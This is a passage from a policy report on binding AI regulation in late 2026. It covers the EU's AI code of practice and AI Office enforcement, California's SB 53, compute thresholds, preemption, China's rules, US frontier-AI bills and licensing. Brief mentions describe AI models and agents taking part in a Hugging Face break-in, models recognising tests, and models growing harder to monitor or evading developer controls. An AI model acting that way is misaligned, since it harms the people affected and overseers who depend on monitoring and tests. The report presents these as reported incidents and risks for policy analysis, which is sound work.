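A code of practice supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with the help of companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, and a third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties and must convince the AI Office in some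 other way that it meets them. The Commission can also take adherence to the code into account when it sets a fine.

The safety chapter is more specific than SB 53. For instance, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about it, even if no one was injured. It must also usually let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

Other parts are vague enough that companies have needed help to interpret them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal study of one commitment, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code distinguishes the managers who own a risk, the staff who support and monitor those managers, the people who provide assurance that the system works, and the board members who oversee the whole arrangement. These four roles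 closely resemble the four layers of control in the White House accord, which the American companies signed more than a year later.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have now signed and are applying it. (A list of more than 180 signatories, which the Commission published in 2026, belongs to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.)

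Four of the six companies that joined the White House accord had already accepted similar duties in Europe, so joining seems less of a new sacrifice. The overlap is also modest evidence that a law in one place can shape promises elsewhere. But the idea may equally have come from banking, where the EU's drafters found it.

The effect of the European rules is hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway. The leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities before the code existed, and some had frameworks before legislators finished the AI Act. But many frameworks appeared only as companies prepared for the code. xAI is perhaps the most suggestive evidence that the rules had an effect, because it accepted the safety chapter despite rejecting the rest of the code and getting a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. However, signing evidently did not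 make its practices good enough for those reviewers.

### The first questions from Brussels

In the year before it could enforce the duties, the Commission held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents them, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

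The Hugging Face break-in happened about three weeks before the office could use any of these powers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai (Gao, 2026). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act. Both reports may be right if the notice arrived at about the same time as the blog post or later.

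Since then the Commission has asked questions and issued warnings:

- 24 August: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. They cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
- 11 September: A Commission spokesman tells companies to get their models under control and says that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
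- October: Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have had questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.
- November: The Commission asks both companies how many incidents there have been, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It also asks about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

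By late November the Commission had not publicly fined a company or restricted a model under these rules. This is unsurprising, because it had gained the power to do so less than four months earlier and European investigations often take years. The Commission also prefers to start with dialogue. This can produce quick improvements when a company cooperates, but outsiders can't see whether it has produced any.

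The requests for information are the best evidence so far that binding rules can achieve something voluntary commitments cannot. When the AI Office found the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, it could demand more, and a company that gave incomplete or misleading answers could be fined. No American official could have done the same under SB 53. The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those answers led to safer practices.

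The size of the possible fines also gives the EU more influence. Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could save $50 million by skipping a safety measure. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, so even a 10% chance of the full amount would cost it more, on average, than it saved.

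The fines matter only if the AI Act applies, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. The Act covers models that a company has put on the European market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. The research model behind most of the break-in was never on sale, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the central doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so the Commission's case is much stronger for that model. A company could exploit the exemption by keeping its most dangerous models in the laboratory.

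The AI Office also has to check what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computing power went into a model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an earlier Pour Demain study found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate may be too high. Still, the office now has a lead scientific adviser, a tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models, which is more than California has set up under SB 53.

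### What the EU postponed

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and legislators agreed. The rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

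The official reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. For example, the law requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but European standards bodies were still working out what this means in practice. Many of the organisations that would check the products were not ready either, nor were many governments. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the main point of contact. Industry had also lobbied for a delay, partly because of the cost.

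Some delay was sensible, because it would have been unfair to fine companies for failing to meet standards that did not exist. But the delay counts against the claim that officials can write workable duties in time. In 2024 they set a deadline that depended on other people's work, and much of that work was late. The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them, although commentators sometimes describe it as a retreat from the whole law.

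The same package shows that the EU can act quickly when a harm is visible and easy to describe. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, under an existing law on online platforms, over sexual images that Grok had produced. Legislators then added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the investigation began. By contrast, the high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

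## What regulation costs: innovation, outdated rules and competition with China

European companies lobbied to delay the high-risk rules partly because of the cost of compliance. Opponents of binding rules also argue that laws go out of date, that large companies use them against small ones, that American states will write conflicting laws, and that China will take the lead while compliance slows its rivals.

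### Innovation

The innovation argument against regulation assumes that compliance takes money and staff away from research, that the prospect of compliance discourages companies from growing or launching products, and that the lost inventions are worth more than the harm the rules prevent. Economists have tested the first two assumptions in other industries.

Under French employment law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen compared firms on either side of that threshold. They found that many firms stay just below it, and that those firms are less likely to innovate.

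Such firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less. Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of people's consumption. However, only incremental patents fell. Firms that did innovate tended to aim for something big enough to take them well past 50 employees. An earlier comparison across countries had found the opposite, that job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation.

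A frontier developer has much less reason to stay small. The main duties in California's SB 53 start at $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was on course to rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion by the end of June 2026, according to 龙's article *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A company growing that fast would not limit its revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework. A threshold based on computing power is easier to stay under, because a developer chooses the size of its training runs.

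The other prominent evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that later reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which ideas would succeed and that the law discouraged good ideas along with bad ones. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, fell by 32% in the long run.

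Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. It had begun clearing out old and low-quality apps at about the same time. On one day, more than a month before the law took effect, the number of apps in its store fell by over 116,000. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, roughly the same share as before.

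This explains the exits convincingly but the fall in new apps less well, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by half on Apple's store. However, the decline began in 2017, so developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing. The GDPR applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data, so there was no good group of unaffected apps for comparison.

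Neither result applies directly to rules for a few large developers. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Many app developers are tiny, and SB 53 does not apply to companies of that size. The finding that success is unpredictable matters more for a law that also covers start-ups, because nobody knows which of them would have become important.

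### What frontier rules might cost

There are few good estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the assessment didn't cover general-purpose models, because the original proposal had no rules for them.

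The table gives a rough idea of the scale, assuming a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year. The other figures are invented, except that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

| Duty | Assumption | Cost | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write frameworks and reports | 100 staff at $500,000 each | $50 million a year | 0.1% |
| Wait 30 days before release | The new model would raise revenue by 10% | About $410 million per model | 0.8% |
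| Monitor agents | $10 billion of computing to watch | $2 billion a year | 4% |

Paperwork is cheap for a company of this size, but waiting and monitoring aren't. A law requiring monitoring would cost a company like OpenAI less than the table suggests, because it already monitors voluntarily. These figures also leave out the benefits to users of an earlier release, which may be larger than the developer's lost sales. Innovation is therefore a weak argument against a reporting duty and a fairly strong one against a long delay, unless the delay prevents serious harm.

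### When computing power stops being a good measure

Some critics argue that AI laws will go out of date because developers change their methods faster than legislators can amend a definition. A rule written for last year's models would then miss dangerous new ones or burden harmless ones. The best example is a rule that uses computing power to define which models it covers.

Legislators chose it for sensible reasons. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Counting operations does well on all three. It does badly if the same ability takes fewer operations every year:

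operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If g is 3, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law would need only 10²⁵ about two years later. If g is 6, the same drop would take about 15 months.

Something like this has already happened. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶. California counts later stages of training as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anthropic's figure also includes those stages, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so different counting methods don't seem to explain the result.

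SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic as a company. A reply to that post points out that "most" means the largest models could have used more compute, and a developer needs to train only one model above the threshold to become a frontier developer. But the law would not apply at all to a rival that never crossed the threshold.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different measure, the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text during the first stage of training. He suggested that companies agree on limits to the loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But the loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic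 compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool, but warns that limiting it alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

Each of the alternatives has a weakness:

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
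|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Partly, from chips and electricity | The same ability takes less of it over time |
| Loss | Roughly | Only with access to the company | Ignores later training, and companies measure it on different data |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from accounts | A small company could build a dangerous model |
| Tests of ability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Results come late, and a model may recognise the test |

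A law can use revenue or computing power to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide what happens next. Anthropic now proposes combining tests of a model's abilities with evidence of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

A law also goes out of date more slowly if officials can update it. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). So how quickly the definition goes out of date is partly a political choice. The EU can add models below its threshold, which reduces this problem but means that companies can't always know in advance whether the strictest rules will apply. Even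 the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that likes SB 53's narrowness, thinks the law's value depends on California continuing to update the definition of "frontier".

### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Applied to AI, the argument is that large developers support regulation because the fixed costs of compliance hurt small companies most. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue needed ten compliance staff at $500,000 each, it would spend 10% of its revenue on them, compared with 0.1% for the large developer above.

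The GDPR provides some evidence for this argument. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, though this drop was temporary. They also found that the market became 17% more concentrated and that Google gained relative to smaller suppliers, although it hadn't written the law.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, said in October 2026 that a bill written by Anthropic, which set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He renewed his criticism on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put the threshold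 at about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If many leading models were trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is close to the frontier, and a higher one would miss some of the models the law is meant to cover. But Sacks is right about the longer term. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will pass any fixed threshold, so the law would gradually cover companies that are far from the frontier. A revenue threshold like California's deals with much of this problem.

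Anthropic's critics also accused it of regulatory capture in June, when it argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development. They saw this as an attempt to hold back competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights, 龙 reports. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in its rivals slowing down. But large companies have resisted regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, and technology lobbyists weakened that law, Winshell found. The final version of SB 53 also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more small companies.

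Knowing whom a rule burdens is more informative than knowing who supports it. A duty to monitor users, for instance, would be much harder on developers of any size that publish their models' weights, because they can't see what users do with a downloaded model. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but the duty may also be justified, since nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

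### Fifty states or one Congress

Companies that accept regulation often still object to state regulation. A developer can't sensibly train one model for Ohio and another for California, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. If state laws conflict, a company might be unable to comply with all of them.

For frontier models, the conflict is so far mostly hypothetical. The American Enterprise Institute notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives companies less time than California to report an incident, but a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. The objection is stronger against laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, where states differ more. It would also be stronger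 if California imposed its own technical standards. On 18 November the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Trump tried to settle the matter with an executive order on 11 December 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department's task force, he told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked two federal agencies to look for ways to override those laws. He also called for a national law that would leave states free to protect children.

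Trump's order has not removed the frontier laws, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The task force could argue that a state is unlawfully burdening trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all of those pigs live outside California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within about ten days of the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule less than two weeks after that.

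Congress has also been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The main attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would move the three states' frontier rules to the federal level and still let state attorneys general enforce them.

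Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a floor into a ceiling. Under a federal floor, every developer must meet a national minimum and states can require more. A ceiling gives companies one set of rules, but if Congress sets it too low, states can't add stronger protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. Industry and labour groups were also unhappy with the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

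The three-year limit is a reasonable answer to some of this, because states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again. But it doesn't help if the important decisions about AI are made within those three years. The case for preemption is therefore much better when the national law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, but Trump's order didn't offer states such a law in return.

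### What China requires of its own developers

The most popular objection in Washington to strict AI rules is that they would let China take the lead. This objection holds only if Chinese developers face lighter rules, American rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose their lead, and losing it would be worse than the risks the rules reduce.

The assumption that China has lighter rules is largely wrong for public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to use lawful training data, take responsibility for illegal output and uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also, in effect, get a licence by passing a security assessment and registering with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

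China's official technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, mostly about content. A developer must have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

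The regulator enforces these rules mainly by controlling entry to the market. It had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. In a campaign that spring, officials took action against more than 3,500 AI products, many for operating without registration. The Eco-Business article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China's extensive framework challenges the idea that global rules must start with the United States and its allies.

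But these rules do relatively little about the dangers that most worry Western safety researchers. They exempt research and any model a company doesn't offer to the public, so they might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. China's national AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it isn't binding. Chinese companies have built strong models under compulsory approval, which is good evidence that binding rules don't always stop innovation, but weaker evidence about rules that would limit training.

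### How large a lead the United States could lose

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. The gap in models was much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

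What a rule does to a seven-month lead depends on how it slows developers. The figures below assume that Chinese companies continue at their present speed:

| American rule | Effect on a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Almost none |
| 30-day wait before each release | Falls to about six months and stays there |
| Development 10% slower | Disappears after almost six years |
| Six-month pause in development | Falls to one month |
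| Permanent ban on frontier training | Disappears after seven months |

A wait before release shrinks the US lead over China only once, because the developer can keep working on the next model in the meantime. A lasting slowdown shrinks it a little more each month. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against most of the laws that legislators have passed so far.

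Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. If a 10% slowdown in the United States caused a 5% slowdown in China, the lead would last almost 12 years instead of six. This effect must shrink as Chinese companies catch up and have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative.

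Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), takes the Chinese threat seriously but still wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he also calls for laws on testing, auditing and the speed of development, along with export controls and an agreement with China on safety. Export controls would help preserve the lead that slower development reduces.

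An agreement would remove much of the competitive problem, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. 龙 reports that Anthropic itself has warned that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a country which cheated could take the lead. Falling computing requirements make this worse, because inspectors are less likely to find a powerful model that needs only a modest data centre than one that needs a vast one.

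### Accidents can also cost a country its lead

Supporters of regulation reply that a disaster could set a country back further than a safety rule would. In aviation, for example, American officials left much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people, and in March 2019 regulators around the world grounded it, with China among the first. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while those of its European rival Airbus rose from 800 to 863.

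Nuclear power is a more doubtful example. The United States authorised no new reactor construction from 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, until 2012. But orders had fallen before the accident because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

AI companies have already lost some time to accidents, which contributed to OpenAI's pauses in training. Those pauses lasted weeks, no longer than the delay a testing law might cause. A catastrophe could lead to a much longer halt, or to a hurried law worse than one legislators had prepared in advance.

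The comparison with Boeing has limits, because airlines could buy from Airbus, whereas an AI disaster might turn the public against every developer, including Chinese ones. A disaster might also harm people who had never used the product, which would give customers less reason to punish the company. The danger of accidents is a reason for a particular rule only if that rule would make accidents less likely. SB 53's reporting duties would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Compulsory monitoring might have, but it would have cost much more.

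## How strong binding measures should be: reporting, licensing, emergency stops and bans

Binding rules on AI vary widely, from a duty to report accidents to a ban on superintelligence. By early December 2026 members of the US Congress had proposed both, along with several measures in between, but none had become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

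### The proposals in Congress

Three bills would create broad federal oversight of frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

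The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. They introduced the bill in July with two more members from each party, and it went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would still have overridden state laws, but only on the catastrophic risks it covered, a change that won over the consumer group Public Knowledge (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

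The other two are newer. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Schiff announced his bill the next day. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate SAFE AI Act, which is about AI-generated sexual images, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).)

Warner's main proposal on frontier models is his July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. In September he asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz objected on 29 September, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

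The table compares Warner's July bill with the three above, a draft that Anthropic circulated privately, and a proposed ban from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A dash marks a term that the published summaries leave out.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Power over a release | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | Frontier models | The National Security Agency (NSA), which gets the weights at least 21 days before release | Fines for releasing a model without giving the NSA access | At least $100,000 a day | — |
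| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July version) | Stronger ones stay |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | — | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a model | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm to third parties | Stronger ones stay |
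| Anthropic's draft | Models above 10²⁵ operations, according to David Sacks | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | The government can block a model only if catastrophe is imminent | — | Overrides some |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | A new Department of AI would police the industry | Permanent ban | — | — |

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) gives the terms of Warner's bill, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives FRONTIER's fine. Both fines are small for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Warner's minimum is less than 0.1% of one day's revenue, and $1 million is less than 1%. Several violations at once would cost more, but losing the right to sell its model would still be a far greater threat to a company.

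When a law takes effect may matter as much as the powers it grants. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

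Senate leaders have discussed a different bargain. John Thune, the majority leader, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

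### One failed test under three bills

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 March. On 1 February, a test shows that the model can give a novice serious help with making a pathogen, and that the filters meant to prevent this fail in one attempt out of 20. The company believes it can fix them before the launch.

Under Anthropic's draft, an independent evaluator would have to decide whether the model posed an imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would then need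 to convince a court, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). If the evaluator thought the risk was serious but not imminent, the company could apparently launch on schedule.

Under the MONITOR Act, the company would instead need approval to launch, so an independent organisation would test the repaired model. If approval had not arrived by 1 March, the launch would have to wait. The government wouldn't need to prove that a disaster was close.

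Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be working inside the company and might well see the failed test. They would check the model against federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the launch if the model still seemed too dangerous. The company would have to address the problem before its own staff used the model. But if the failure came within 18 months of the law's enactment, the secretary would probably have only the emergency power.

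The bills differ most in what happens if nobody has made a decision by launch day. Anthropic's draft lets the company go ahead, while MONITOR makes it wait. Letting the company go ahead can easily turn a testing law into a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a government body, CAISI, must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses the deadline. The strength of this requirement depends on whether CAISI has enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

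### Reporting, and who does the testing

Reporting is the least burdensome kind of binding duty, and its main weakness so far has been the definition of an incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act improves on California's law. It would give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four triggers for a report don't require harm to anyone, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, would have been much more likely to count as an incident under the Act than under California's law. The Act would also create a public register of large frontier developers.

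Warner's July bill instead makes government testing compulsory but leaves incident reporting voluntary (Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). This seems backwards, since reporting costs a company far less than testing and would let the government learn of failures that no test was designed to find.

The sponsors also disagree about whether officials or private organisations should test the models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports the June draft, arguing that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet and that competing private organisations might invent them faster than one agency could. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of assessors.

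An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. That would stop companies from paying more for favorable results, but an evaluator that reports problems may still lose next year's contract.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy all three changes without hiring government testers. The July FRONTIER Act instead has Congress's audit office report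 each year on whether verification organisations remain independent.

Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that truly independent monitors inside companies were one of the most promising ideas. The SAFE AI Act takes this idea furthest. Unlike testers who receive the finished model three weeks before release, embedded evaluators can observe a model during development, when the incidents of summer 2026 occurred.

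### Licensing

The classic argument for licensing comes from medicine. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 babies around the world, but officials counted only 17 in the United States, where the agency had never approved it for sale.

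Licensing is especially useful when the harm would be irreversible. It also removes some of the competitive pressure on a careful company, because a rival can't release an untested model first. And it doesn't rely on officials learning of a danger in time to intervene, because a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it.

The benefit depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are truly dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of safe ones. (These figures are invented.)

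| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
| 990 safe models | about 50 | about 940 |

The regulator would refuse 58 models, 50 of them safe, or about six safe models for every dangerous one. If each mistaken refusal delays a model by six months and costs the developer $2.5 billion in revenue, stopping one dangerous model costs a little over $15 billion. That would be well worth paying to prevent a pandemic but not an ordinary data breach, so a licensing law should be limited to catastrophic risks. This figure also excludes the cost of delays to the models that pass.

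Opponents fear that regulators will be too cautious because they get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for benefits the public never saw. For example, a hospital patient wouldn't know that a delayed model would have saved them. Deadlines can help, but an understaffed regulator may respond by refusing more applications. A licence for releases also does little about models a company uses only internally, unless the law covers internal use, as the SAFE AI Act does.

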